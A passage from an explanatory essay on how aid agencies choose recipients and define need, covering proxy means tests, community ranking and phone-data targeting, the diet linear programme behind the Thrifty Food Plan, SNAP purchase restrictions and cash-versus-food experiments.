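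1. Survey a sample of households in detail, recording what they consume as well as their housing, possessions, family members, schooling and work.
2. Run a regression, usually on the logarithm of consumption per person, to find the weight on each visible trait that best predicts consumption in the sample.
3. Record the same traits for every household that might qualify, and apply the weights to get a predicted consumption for each.
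4. Set a cutoff and pay the households below it, or pay from the bottom of the list upwards until the places run out.

Suppose the regression gives this formula for monthly consumption per person in dollars, where each yes-or-no trait counts as 1 or 0:

ln(consumption) = 4.0 − 0.10 × (household members) + 0.20 × (metal roof) + 0.30 × (motorbike)

A family of six with a thatched roof and no motorbike scores 3.4, which converts to about $30 a month. The same family with a motorbike scores 3.7, or about $40. If the cutoff is $35, the motorbike disqualifies them from the grant, even if it no longer runs or the father needs it to get to work.

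The formula uses the family's answers but has no term for what the family wants, and officials prefer answers they can verify. De Wachter and Galiani add that some variables that predict poverty well are unsuitable for the formula because people can easily change them. For example, a family might leave a roof unrepaired to keep a grant.

In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 20 are poor, and a programme has 20 places. The agency picks the 20 households with the lowest predicted consumption, and 12 of them are poor. The exclusion error and the inclusion error are both 8 out of 20, or 40%. They match because there are as many places as poor households, so each poor household that misses out leaves a place for one that is not poor. A lottery would do much worse, on average reaching only four poor households, with both errors at 80%.

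Extra places would lower the exclusion error but could raise the inclusion error. If the agency doubled the places to 40, and the next 20 households on the list included 5 poor ones, the exclusion error would drop to 15% and the inclusion error would rise to 57.5%. Some researchers calculate the inclusion error by dividing the number of non-poor recipients by the number of non-poor households instead of the total number of recipients. With the original 20 places, that gives 10% (8 of 80) instead of 40% (8 of 20), although the same households receive aid.

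### Why poor households miss the cutoff

A family can become poor in a week, but its possessions change slowly. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a family whose earner falls ill and cannot work. A formula based on possessions may classify the family as not poor because it still has a large house, but neighbours who see how the family lives would know that it is poor.

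Extra detail improves the estimates only up to a point. In the Indonesian test that Alatas and colleagues studied, the government used 49 indicators and fitted a separate formula for each district. On average, the formulas explained 48% of the variation in consumption. The rest came from things the indicators missed, such as illness, debts or money from relatives, and from errors in measuring consumption.

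Ordinary regression also tends to overestimate the consumption of the poorest families, because it predicts the average for households with the same traits, and these averages vary less than the households themselves do. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, tested several versions of the method on data from nine African countries. The standard version helped to filter out people who were not poor, but it also excluded many who were, which reduced its effect on poverty. Methods that focus on the poor generally did better. One of these is quantile regression, which predicts a low point in the range of likely consumption instead of the average.

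In a 2016 working-paper version of their study, Brown and her co-authors assumed a budget that would have ended poverty if the government had known exactly what everyone consumed. With that budget, none of the methods they tested brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting value. Paying everyone the same amount, or using a simple scorecard based on who lives in the household, reduced poverty about as much as the more elaborate formulas. This is a strong argument against spending much on a complicated test, at least where poverty is widespread and survey data are limited.

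### Letting neighbours rank each other

Indonesia had practical reasons to look for an alternative. The World Bank estimated that 47% of poor households missed out on the country's national cash programme in 2005–2006, and more than 2,000 village officials later refused to take part because of protests over the lists of recipients. Working with the government, Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned 640 villages to one of three ways of choosing the roughly 30% of households that would receive a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3).

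In the formula villages, government surveyors visited every household and ranked them by predicted consumption. In the community villages, residents met and ranked the households. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the richest household and the other for the poorest, and held up cards with the names of two households. Residents decided which was better off, then placed each further card along the string in the same way. The ranking took an average of 1.68 hours. In the hybrid villages, residents did the same ranking, but surveyors then applied the formula to the households at the poor end and made the final decision.

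The researchers had measured household consumption separately beforehand. They counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. Each figure below for community and hybrid villages is the average in formula villages plus the estimated difference from that average.

| Outcome | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
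| Non-poor households paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| All households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Village heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Average complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The differences in the share of poor households left out are too small to distinguish from chance. Non-poor households made up roughly 41% of recipients in formula villages and 47% in community villages. Most of the extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line, and the community meetings did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme paying 100,000 rupiah a month. The poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with community ranking, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

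Village leaders don't seem to have steered the money to their friends. In half the community and hybrid villages, only a few people chosen by the village head attended the meeting, and the error rate was the same as in the other half. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to be paid under community ranking than under the formula. But the payment was worth only about a day's wages, and leaders might behave differently if it were worth several months' income. Fatigue was a more visible problem. In community villages, the last household to be ranked was about 5.6 percentage points more likely to be wrongly paid or wrongly left out than the first, although the estimate is imprecise.

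Alatas and colleagues think residents' disagreement with the government was mostly about what poverty is. Lack of information does not explain residents' choices well, because they knew things about each other's consumption that the formula missed. They also gave more weight to a family's ability to earn, and ranked a widow's household as poorer than another household that consumed the same amount. Before the experiment, residents had placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The community's rankings matched these self-assessments better than the formula's did (a correlation of about 0.45 against 0.34) but matched measured consumption worse (0.39 against 0.45).

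Some of the errors in the table therefore reflect a difference in standards. If residents considered widows poor because widows are more exposed to the next bad harvest, they were allowing for risk, while the government's formula estimated only present consumption. Residents may still be wrong about some households, since some people who have been poor for years may place themselves too high on a ladder.

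The hybrid was the least attractive of the three methods. It cost the most, at $166 a village against $146 for the formula and $65 for the community meeting. It made about as many errors as the meeting. Ordinary residents were no more satisfied with it than with the formula, perhaps because officials had asked for their judgement and then overruled it. Residents elsewhere may not prefer local choice. In Niger, people who were left out of a cash programme found formulas more legitimate than selection by the community, which was open to manipulation.

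### Making people apply

Residents at those meetings judged one another's needs. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment in 400 Indonesian villages, which compared two ways of enrolling families in a programme worth about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, the government, as usual, drew up a list from old surveys and local leaders' suggestions, visited the families on it and enrolled those who passed a test of about 30 assets. In the other half, families had to apply by travelling a few kilometres to a registration site, queuing and taking the same test there. Applicants lost about half a day's work.

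Beneficiaries in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than those in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. Some of this improvement came from including families the government's list had left out. But when the researchers simulated testing everyone at home, beneficiaries in the application villages were still poorer on average than those the simulation selected. Among families with similar assets, those who applied tended to be poorer. A family whose breadwinner had just fallen ill could still have the assets of a better-off family, but it had a stronger reason to make the trip to apply.

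The asset test was imprecise. Even the very poorest families rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, and those with over twice the threshold income still had a 5% to 10% chance. Richer families seem to have stayed at home because they realised they would probably fail. In the researchers' model of the decision, this expectation accounts for most of the improvement. Moving the registration site further away reduced applications from rich and poor alike, and the people who received benefits were no poorer than those selected when the site was closer. This result casts doubt on the belief that only the truly needy will clear added hurdles.

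Only about 60% of the very poorest applied. An agency that relied on applications alone would miss the other 40%, who are like Bradshaw's woman in the overcrowded house. Some of them perhaps could not afford to lose half a day's pay.

### Phone records in Togo

The government of Togo had to choose recipients during the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials could not easily go from house to house and the country had no register of poor households. Its Novissi programme, launched in April 2020, registered people by mobile phone. They dialled a short code and entered a few details from their voter cards, but were not asked what they ate, owed or needed most.

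When the programme expanded to rural areas with funding from the charity GiveDirectly, researchers estimated poverty with a proxy means test that used phone records instead of assets such as roofs and motorbikes. They surveyed several thousand phone users about their living standards and matched the answers to patterns in their calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. A machine-learning model then used those patterns to predict the consumption of other subscribers in the country's 100 poorest cantons. The programme paid registered people there whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day.

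Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, found that this approach reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% relative to the geographic options the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. Compared with methods that use a full household register, it would have increased them by 9% to 35%. Togo had no such register, so the researchers' case for phone records was strongest in an emergency. A government that has had several years to survey its population has less justification for relying on them.

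Applicants could find almost nothing to correct in the information used to score them. A woman can tell a surveyor that her motorbike is broken, but she is unlikely to know how her pattern of calls affected her score. People without a phone or a voter card faced a bigger obstacle than a low ranking, because they had trouble registering at all.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), a later randomised study by much of the same team, found another weakness. People who received the Togo payments reported better food security and mental health in surveys, but estimates from phone data did not detect the improvement. Phone records can help distinguish poorer subscribers from richer ones across a country, but they seem to be bad at detecting a recent change in one person's life. A woman who lost her job last month could therefore look about as well off as before. An ordinary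 proxy means test has the same problem with a family that has lost its income but still has a large house.

### Jordan's points for cars and electricity

Jordan asked applicants for far more information than Togo did. In *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch examined a cash programme that Jordan's National Aid Fund ran with World Bank support. Families first had to meet basic eligibility rules. An algorithm then used 57 social and economic indicators to rank eligible families from least poor to poorest, and the fund paid the families ranked as poorest until the money ran out.

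Some of those indicators could count against families in serious hardship. A family in a remote village might keep an old car to fetch water, but the car made the family look better off. High electricity use did too, although a badly insulated home with old appliances can use a lot of power. Jordanian women who marry foreigners cannot pass on their citizenship, so the system could also undercount the people in their households and treat their families as less poor than they were.

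These are different kinds of mistake. Car ownership is associated with higher consumption on average, so an accurate regression would probably give it a positive weight and still misjudge the family that needs a car for water. Leaving children out of the household count is an error in the record, and no choice of weights would make it fair. Human Rights Watch relied largely on interviews, which can show that such cases happen but not how common they are. It argued that Jordan should move towards support for everyone. A supporter of targeting could answer that the fund should correct its indicators and spend the same budget on fewer people. Brown and colleagues' African results suggest that support for everyone may sacrifice less poverty reduction than its opponents expect.

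### When spending stands in for illness

Some American patients looked less needy because they had received less care, much as families in Jordan looked less needy because of what they used. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex conditions, and many use commercial risk-prediction models to choose the patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such model at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

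The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost partly reflects need, since sicker people usually need more treatment. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely reasons. The model predicted these lower costs correctly and therefore gave Black patients lower scores.

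Patients above the 97th percentile of the score were automatically identified for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

They then trained three new models on the same records, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the top-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, 21% when it predicted avoidable cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of proxy greatly changed the makeup of this group, even though people might loosely describe all three models as predicting "need".

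Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with a direct measure of health. An accuracy check would not have revealed it, because the original model was good at the task its designers had set. Asking patients what care they wanted might also have missed it, if those who distrusted the hospital asked for less. Even the direct measure estimates how ill patients are, not how much they would gain from care, and some patients with five chronic conditions may benefit little from an extra nurse.

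### The poorest or the most helped

Most cash programmes assume that a grant does the most good for the poorest family. There is a sound reason for this, because $10 matters more to someone with $20 than to someone with $200. De Wachter and Galiani build the idea into a formula. Let W be a household's income and v(W) the value society places on its having that income, where each extra dollar adds less value than the last. For a household with visible traits x and a transfer of t, the expected gain is

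E[v(W + t) − v(W) | x].

With one size of grant, the agency pays the households with the largest expected gains first and continues until the budget runs out.

This can produce a different list from a proxy means test. Suppose one household certainly has an income of $40, while another is equally likely to have $20 or $60. Both have a predicted income of $40, so both fail a test with a cutoff of $35. If v is the natural logarithm, a $10 grant has an expected value of 0.22 for the first household and 0.28 for the second. The second value is higher because that household may be very poor, so the agency should help it first. But the method needs a good estimate of the whole range of possible incomes, and De Wachter and Galiani acknowledge that a bad estimate could make the list far from optimal.

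It also assumes that $10 adds $10 to anyone's income. A family with a market stall might turn a grant into much more than its value, while a family whose members are too old or ill to work might simply spend it. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility with data from GiveDirectly's $1,000 grants to households in thatched homes in rural Kenya. Villages were randomly assigned to receive grants or not, so the researchers could estimate gains by comparing similar households with and without grants.

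The detailed figures here come from the 2022 working paper. The researchers used 16 facts about each of 4,749 households, such as its size and main possessions, to predict how much the household would consume without a grant and how much a grant would add. Their method combined many decision trees. They then compared the half of households predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most. Some households belonged to both groups.

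The most deprived half of households consumed 31% less per person than the average, while the half that gained most from the grant consumed 25% more. The grant raised household consumption by 64% more in the high-gain half than in the most deprived half. Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and gain. Larger families were better off per person and gained more, possibly because they could spare someone to start a business. Every household received the same sum, so a large gain for a big family could still be modest per member.

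Whether the larger gain justifies passing over poorer families depends on how much the agency dislikes inequality. Haushofer and colleagues express this dislike in terms of risk aversion. A person who is indifferent to risk would accept a certain $50 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing, while a risk-averse person would accept less. For consumption, an agency would prefer to target the most deprived half only if its dislike of inequality matched the risk aversion of someone who would accept about $36 or less. Average choices in a Nairobi laboratory imply a figure of about $49. In the published article, they conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

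"Extremely" is a value judgement that reasonable people could reject. How someone bets with their own money is weak evidence of how a society should weigh a hungry family against a more comfortable one. An agency that rejected that judgement would still not have to choose between the two halves, because it could rank households on both predictions together. Haushofer and colleagues did this assuming a stronger dislike of inequality (equivalent to settling for $33), and 64% of the households selected for their gains in consumption were still outside the most deprived half.

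The ranking of the widow, the labourer's family and the trader can change even when the predictions do not. *Optimal allocations to heterogeneous agents with an application to stimulus checks* (Nygaard, Sørensen and Wang, 2022) describes a family of rules with one setting, λ, for the planner's dislike of inequality. At λ = 1, the planner adds up gains, and the trader comes first with a gain of $20. At λ = −1, the planner values each household by how far the grant reduces 1 divided by its spending. The widow then comes first with 1/30 − 1/35, or 0.0048, compared with 0.0042 for the trader and 0.0034 for the labourer's family. Neither setting puts the labourer's family first, because the calculation leaves out the danger of eviction. Researchers can also infer the values implied by a programme's rankings.

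The Kenyan result was weaker for food. On an index of food security, which measures how often people skipped meals, the most deprived households gained as much as those predicted to gain most. Haushofer and colleagues prefer total food consumption, which rose about twice as much in the households predicted to gain most. They argue that the index works like a per-person measure and therefore understates gains in large families. Their argument is fair if the aim is to add up all the benefits, but an agency trying to prevent hunger has good reason to look at skipped meals.

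There are other reasons not to apply the Kenyan result everywhere. The study covered one-off grants over less than two years, in villages where most families owned land and differences in wealth were fairly small. Haushofer and colleagues note that research on a cash programme in Niger found no such trade-off. The paper discloses that Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board. Widows' households and those with few adults of working age gained less, so ranking by gain could divert money from people who already have fewer opportunities. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that these households may need longer or different support.

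Expected gain also depends on whose idea of a good result the model uses. Haushofer and colleagues point out that the planner's measure might reflect what households want, or might be paternalistic, for example by favouring families that invest over those that spend. If a widow gave half her grant to her sister, a model of her own consumption would show a small gain, even though she had used the money as she wished. The two groups in Kenya did not differ significantly in how much money they gave to other households, so generosity does not explain the gap there.

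## Food: the computed minimum diet and the choice of what to eat

An agency that hands out food decides what a family eats, while a family that receives cash, as the Kenyan households did, decides for itself. Even an agency that gives money for groceries has to work out what an adequate diet costs, which economists have been trying to calculate since the 1940s.

### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1945 the American economist George Stigler asked how cheaply a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds could meet his nutritional requirements. He took the retail prices of 77 foods and the recommended amounts of nine nutrients: calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. At 1939 prices, the cheapest diet he could find cost $39.93 a year, or about 11 cents a day. It consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans.

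In general terms, let xⱼ be the amount of food j that the man eats, pⱼ its price, aᵢⱼ the amount of nutrient i in one unit of it, and bᵢ the amount of nutrient i that he requires. The diet problem is to

minimise Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i, with no xⱼ below zero.

The quantity to minimise is called the objective and the requirements are called constraints. Because doubling the amount of a food doubles both its cost and its nutrients, the problem is a linear programme. Stigler had no direct method for solving one. He eliminated any food whose nutrients a mixture of other foods could supply for less money, and experimented with the few left.

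The mathematician George Dantzig found a direct method, the simplex algorithm, in 1947. It starts with a combination of foods at one corner of the range of permitted diets and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner until no neighbour is cheaper. To test it, Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards gave Stigler's data to nine clerks with desk calculators. They needed about 120 working days between them, according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), which draws on Dantzig's recollections. The true minimum was $39.69, which was 24 cents less than Stigler's figure.

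The diet is dull because a linear programme of this kind always has a cheapest solution with no more foods than requirements. A man with nine requirements never needs more than nine foods, however many are in the shops. The solution can also change abruptly. When evaporated milk and navy beans became more expensive during the war, both dropped out of Stigler's diet for 1944.

The low-cost diets that professional dieticians published at the time cost two or three times as much as Stigler's. He attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods, and wrote of his own diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". He still thought it useful to calculate the cost of physical needs separately from the cost of everything else people look for in food.

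That separation is harder to make than Stigler suggested. Some of the extra money paid for wants, such as a more respectable cut of meat. But some of it paid for meals that people would finish, and uneaten food, like the tinned pork in the relief parcel, meets no need.

### Dantzig's vinegar

In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals. This time he wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day, rather than to save money. Since he had no measurements of fullness, he used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water as a proxy, and entered data on more than 500 foods.

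The first solution was a slightly odd set of meals plus 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as containing no water, so every gallon counted as filling. He removed vinegar and ran the program again, and the new diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it.

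Dantzig limited himself to three cubes a day. The next diet contained two pounds of bran, and when he limited the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced it. His wife, Anne, had to cook these meals. She then took the good ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar came from a data error and the bouillon from a missing constraint, and Dantzig could correct both. The bran and molasses were harder to fix because they came from the objective, which used dry weight as a measure of fullness. With that objective, some dense food was likely to dominate the diet, and limiting foods one at a time would only bring in the next. Anne could do better because she knew what her husband would eat. Nobody had entered that information, partly because it seemed too obvious.

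### What a preference costs

A two-food version of the problem can show the price of a preference. Suppose flour costs $1 a kilo and provides 4 units of energy and 1 of protein. Beans cost $2 a kilo and provide 3 units of each. A household needs 12 units of energy and 6 of protein. If F is kilos of flour and B is kilos of beans, the task is to minimise F + 2B subject to

4F + 3B ≥ 12 (energy)

F + 3B ≥ 6 (protein).

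The cheapest diet meets both requirements exactly. Subtracting the second line from the first gives 3F = 6, so the household buys 2 kg of flour and then needs 1.33 kg of beans to get enough protein. The total is $4.67. Flour alone would cost $6, because the household would need 6 kg to get enough protein, and beans alone would cost $8.

Now suppose the household will eat at most 1 kg of beans. That kilo provides 3 units of protein, so the other 3 have to come from 3 kg of flour. The diet then costs $5.00, which is 33 cents more than it would without the limit on beans.

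| Beans the household will eat | Flour bought | Beans bought | Cost | Cost of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 2 kg | 1.33 kg | $4.67 | none |
| At most 1 kg | 3 kg | 1 kg | $5.00 | $0.33 |
| None | 6 kg | none | $6.00 | $1.33 |

An agency could decide that 33 cents is too much to pay for a dislike of beans and provide only $4.67. If it provides cash, the household buys 1 kg of beans and 2.67 kg of flour, which give it plenty of energy and 5.67 units of protein, slightly less than it needs. If the agency instead provides the cheapest diet in a box, the household leaves a third of a kilo of beans uneaten and gets only 11 units of energy and 5 of protein, less than it needs of both. It could match the cash diet only by selling the spare beans at the full shop price.

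The solution also gives each requirement a price, which economists call a shadow price. If the household needed one more unit of protein, its cheapest diet would cost 56 cents more, while one more unit of energy would add only 11 cents. An agency can use shadow prices to find the requirements that make a diet expensive, which are the ones whose scientific basis most deserves checking.

### The Thrifty Food Plan

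Most American food aid comes through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still widely known as food stamps. In the 2024 fiscal year, it paid more than 40 million people an average of $187 a month each (Frisvold and Lozano Rojas, 2026, *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*). The maximum benefit depends on a computed diet called the Thrifty Food Plan, the cheapest of four food plans that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) maintains. Households with some income receive less. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) traces the plan back to Stigler's problem.

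The USDA's model reverses part of that problem. Stigler put cost in the objective and ignored what people liked to eat. In the Thrifty Food Plan, cost is a constraint, along with the nutritional requirements, and the objective concerns existing habits. The model looks for the diet that differs least from what Americans with healthy diets already eat. In simplified form, if cⱼ is current consumption of food j and wⱼ is the weight given to departures from it, the task is to

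minimise Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ)²

subject to the nutritional requirements and Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ ≤ the budget.

The model therefore includes a kind of revealed preference, but that of the average healthy eater, not of any particular family on SNAP. A family that keeps kosher or has no oven gets a benefit based on the same habits as everyone else's. But because SNAP pays with a debit card, the family can choose a different diet within the model's budget.

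How much those habits matter depends on how tight the budget is. Suppose the household in the two-food example now eats 5 kg of flour and no beans, and the model gives equal weight to a kilo of either. On a budget of $4.50, no diet meets the requirements. At $4.67, only one does, so habits can't affect the result. At $5.00, the permitted diet closest to the household's usual one is 3 kg of flour and 1 kg of beans. At $5.50, it is 4.5 kg of flour and 0.5 kg of beans, which is much closer to what the household eats now.

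The USDA ran into this last difficulty in 2021. In earlier revisions it had kept the plan's inflation-adjusted cost constant and fitted a diet to that budget. This time its researchers concluded that no diet within the old budget could meet both the nutritional requirements and current dietary guidelines. They raised the budget until the model found a solution, which increased the maximum benefit by an average of 21%.

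Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan*, rebuilt the model to see which parts of it drove the results. The solution used only 29 of the 97 food categories and was very different from what people currently eat. The cost limit had the most influence, followed by the requirements for energy and vitamin E and the rules about particular food groups, such as dairy. Existing eating habits had less influence than these constraints. They found that relaxing the dairy rule would allow a cheaper plan, while a plan closer to people's current diet would cost more.

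The 21% increase therefore depended on the food-group rules as well as on physiology. Using the same model, someone could defend a smaller benefit by arguing that adults can do without much milk, or a larger one by arguing that poor families should be able to eat roughly what other people eat. People who disagree can at least argue about the same calculation, because the USDA provides the model's code and input files with *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021*.

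Congress has since ruled out another increase of this kind. Under the budget law of July 2025, the USDA must adjust the plan's cost every October in line with general consumer prices. It may not revise the plan's contents before October 2027, and any later revision may not raise the cost (U.S. Congress, 2025). If a future revision finds that no adequate diet fits the budget, officials will have to loosen a requirement. Benefits will also buy less food if grocery prices rise faster than prices in general. In *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21*, the Congressional Research Service expects some of the law's other provisions to reduce households' monthly benefits.

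### Limits on what food stamps can buy

Until 2026, SNAP recipients could use their benefits for almost any food except hot meals. The formula set the benefit amount, and households chose the food. States had proposed excluding unhealthy products since the 1970s, and the USDA had always refused. In 2025 it began to approve such requests as demonstration projects. Nebraska's project, for example, changed the legal definition of food from "any food or food product for home consumption" to one that left out soda and energy drinks, according to the approval letter (USDA, 2025).

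By early December 2026, restrictions were in force in 12 states, and 7 more had approval to begin in 2027 or 2028, according to the dates in *SNAP benefits update* (Blake, 2026). Utah excludes only soft drinks, Florida also excludes candy, energy drinks and ready-made desserts, and Arkansas excludes fruit drinks that are less than half juice. Before a court intervened, Iowa's rule covered every food the state taxes except plants and seeds for growing food, according to USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*.

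In June 2026 a federal judge struck down the approvals for Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and West Virginia, ruling that they conflicted with the definition of food in federal law. *USDA takes new SNAP waiver approach following court ruling* (Moran, 2026) reported that the USDA responded by inviting public comments on new requests. On 30 November the department again approved Nebraska's restrictions, which will cover drinks from 1 January 2027 and candy from March. Most of the 58 comments on Nebraska's plan opposed it, but the department judged none of them significant, according to *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States* (Sanders, 2026). Lawyers for SNAP recipients have asked the court to block the new approvals, and in November they filed a class action against the restrictions in 18 other states.

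Standard economic theory predicts that these rules will have very little effect. More than 80% of SNAP households spend more on eligible food than their benefit covers and pay the difference themselves. Economists call such households inframarginal. A family with $300 in benefits and a $400 grocery bill can buy soda with its own $100 and drink as much of it as before.

Frisvold and Lozano Rojas tested this prediction in the ten states that introduced restrictions between January and April 2026, using purchases that a large panel of households recorded from receipts and retailer accounts. SNAP households bought 13% less soda, or about 24 ounces less a month. The quarter of households most likely to be inframarginal, whose purchases in theory should not have changed, cut their soda purchases by more, 40 ounces a month. Purchases of water and sports drinks did not change. Frisvold and Lozano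 Rojas think people treat SNAP money as a separate budget and take the restriction as a signal about what the money is for.

A reduction of 24 ounces is two cans a month for a whole household, or about 9 kilocalories a day if all of it was sugared soda. The study covers only the first few months and did not measure health. It does show that the form of a benefit can affect behaviour even when a household could easily get round the rule. It is less clear what recipients wanted. Some may have been glad of a reason to buy less soda, while others may have wanted it as much as ever but felt embarrassed or confused at the till.

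The restrictions also apply one judgement about need to everybody. A sugary drink is a want for most people, and a state can reasonably ask whether public money should pay for it. But juice or regular soda is a standard emergency treatment for a person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped. The USDA points out that she can still buy it with other money, but she may have none left at the end of the month.

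### Food, vouchers and cash

Restricting what people can buy limits their choice less than handing them a sack of rice. Several governments and aid agencies have tested how much the form of food aid matters by randomly assigning places to receive one form or another.

The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, ran one of these experiments in 2011 in towns in northern Ecuador, among Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians. Neighbourhoods received food, vouchers, cash or nothing. Households that received aid got six monthly transfers worth $40 each. The food was rice, lentils, vegetable oil and tinned sardines. People could spend the vouchers on approved foods in certain supermarkets, and they could withdraw the cash from a bank machine and use it for anything.

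Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues (2014), in *Cash, Food, or Vouchers?*, found that all three forms increased the quantity and quality of what people ate. Across the three, the value of food consumed rose by about 13% and calories by about 10%. Food parcels increased calories the most, and vouchers increased variety the most. Delivery costs differed far more than the benefits did. Delivering a cash transfer or a voucher cost about $3, while delivering the food cost more than $11. If the $40 of aid costs the same in each form, a budget that feeds 100 households with parcels would reach about 120 with cash.

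An agency trying to prevent acute hunger could still defend the parcels, since they provided more calories. If people have enough calories but eat little besides rice, vouchers look best. The experiment doesn't show how much the cash was worth to people who spent part of it on shoes or bus fares, because a survey of diets doesn't count those purchases.

Mexico's experiment addressed the fear that poor families will waste cash. The government randomly assigned about 200 poor villages in the south to receive a monthly box of ten foods, a cash payment of 150 pesos, or nothing. The box included beans, rice, corn flour, oil and fortified powdered milk, and would have cost roughly a third more than the cash payment in local shops.

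In *Testing Paternalism* (2014), Jesse Cunha reports that the box did not raise total food consumption more than a cash transfer of the same value. Most families were already spending more on food than the box was worth, so they could use its contents in place of food they would have bought. Some families did receive more of a particular food than they would have chosen, and women's and children's intake of some nutrients differed slightly between the box and cash groups. These differences did not lead to meaningfully better health. Cunha found little sign that families spent the cash on alcohol or tobacco.

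The Mexican evidence makes it hard to justify the box as protection against bad choices, but the box had another advantage. In *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) found that trucking food into villages increased the supply and lowered local food prices by about 4%, while cash hardly changed prices on average. The price effects were much larger in remote villages with few shops. A family that would choose cash for itself might therefore be better off if the whole village received food.

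In Indonesia, the form of the aid affected how much of it reached the intended households. The national programme was supposed to give each poor household on its list a monthly ration of subsidised rice, but village leaders often divided the rice among many more families. The government then decided to replace the rice with electronic vouchers of about the same value, which the listed household could spend on rice and eggs at private shops. It randomised the timing across 105 districts.

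Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Food Vouchers*, found that households on the list received 46% more assistance in the voucher districts. Among the poorest 15% of households, poverty fell by 20%. Recipients also got better rice and ate more eggs. Choice probably explains only a small part of these gains, because a voucher for rice and eggs offers little choice. The main change was that the card belonged to one household, and a village leader could not share it out.

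Those village leaders may have shared the rice to keep the peace with families whom the official list missed. The earlier Indonesian ranking experiment showed that residents have their own ideas about who is poor. But the fall in poverty among the poorest suggests that the sharing had left them worse off.

### Why many Indian households preferred grain

In 2011, the economist Reetika Khera and a team of researchers asked about 1,200 poor rural households in nine Indian states whether they preferred food or cash. All the households were entitled to cheap grain from government ration shops. *Cash vs. In-Kind Transfers* (Khera, 2014) reports that about two-thirds preferred food and fewer than a fifth preferred cash, even though cash would have let them buy the same grain or something else.

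Their reasons had a lot to do with delivery. Many lived far from a bank or a good market. Some expected prices to rise faster than the government would raise the payment, and some worried that the household would spend the money on other things. A 35-kilo ration stays the same size when the price of rice doubles, so the government carries the risk of rising prices. American households have less of this protection now that Congress has tied SNAP to general inflation.

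Preferences also varied with how well the ration shops worked. Support for food was very high in states such as Andhra Pradesh and Chhattisgarh, where families usually received their full ration. Cash was more popular in Bihar, where the shops were much less reliable. This contrast suggests that people were judging how well their local systems worked, and their answers would probably change if the banks improved or the shops got worse. They may also partly have been choosing what they were used to, as few had ever received regular cash payments.

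Khera's findings complicate the usual view that giving cash respects people's wishes. Replacing grain with money in Chhattisgarh to give poor families more choice would have overridden the choice that most of them had stated. In much of Bihar, giving grain instead of money would have done the same. A national programme that offered only grain or only cash would disappoint many people.

### Bidding for food at Feeding America

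Feeding America, a charity that supplies around 200 regional food banks in the United States, faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Manufacturers and retailers give it food by the truckload, and it has to decide which food bank gets each load. Until 2005 it used a need formula, which gave each food bank a target based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. Staff kept the food banks in a queue, with those furthest below their targets first, and offered the next load to the one at the front, which had a few hours to accept it and arrange to pay for the transport.

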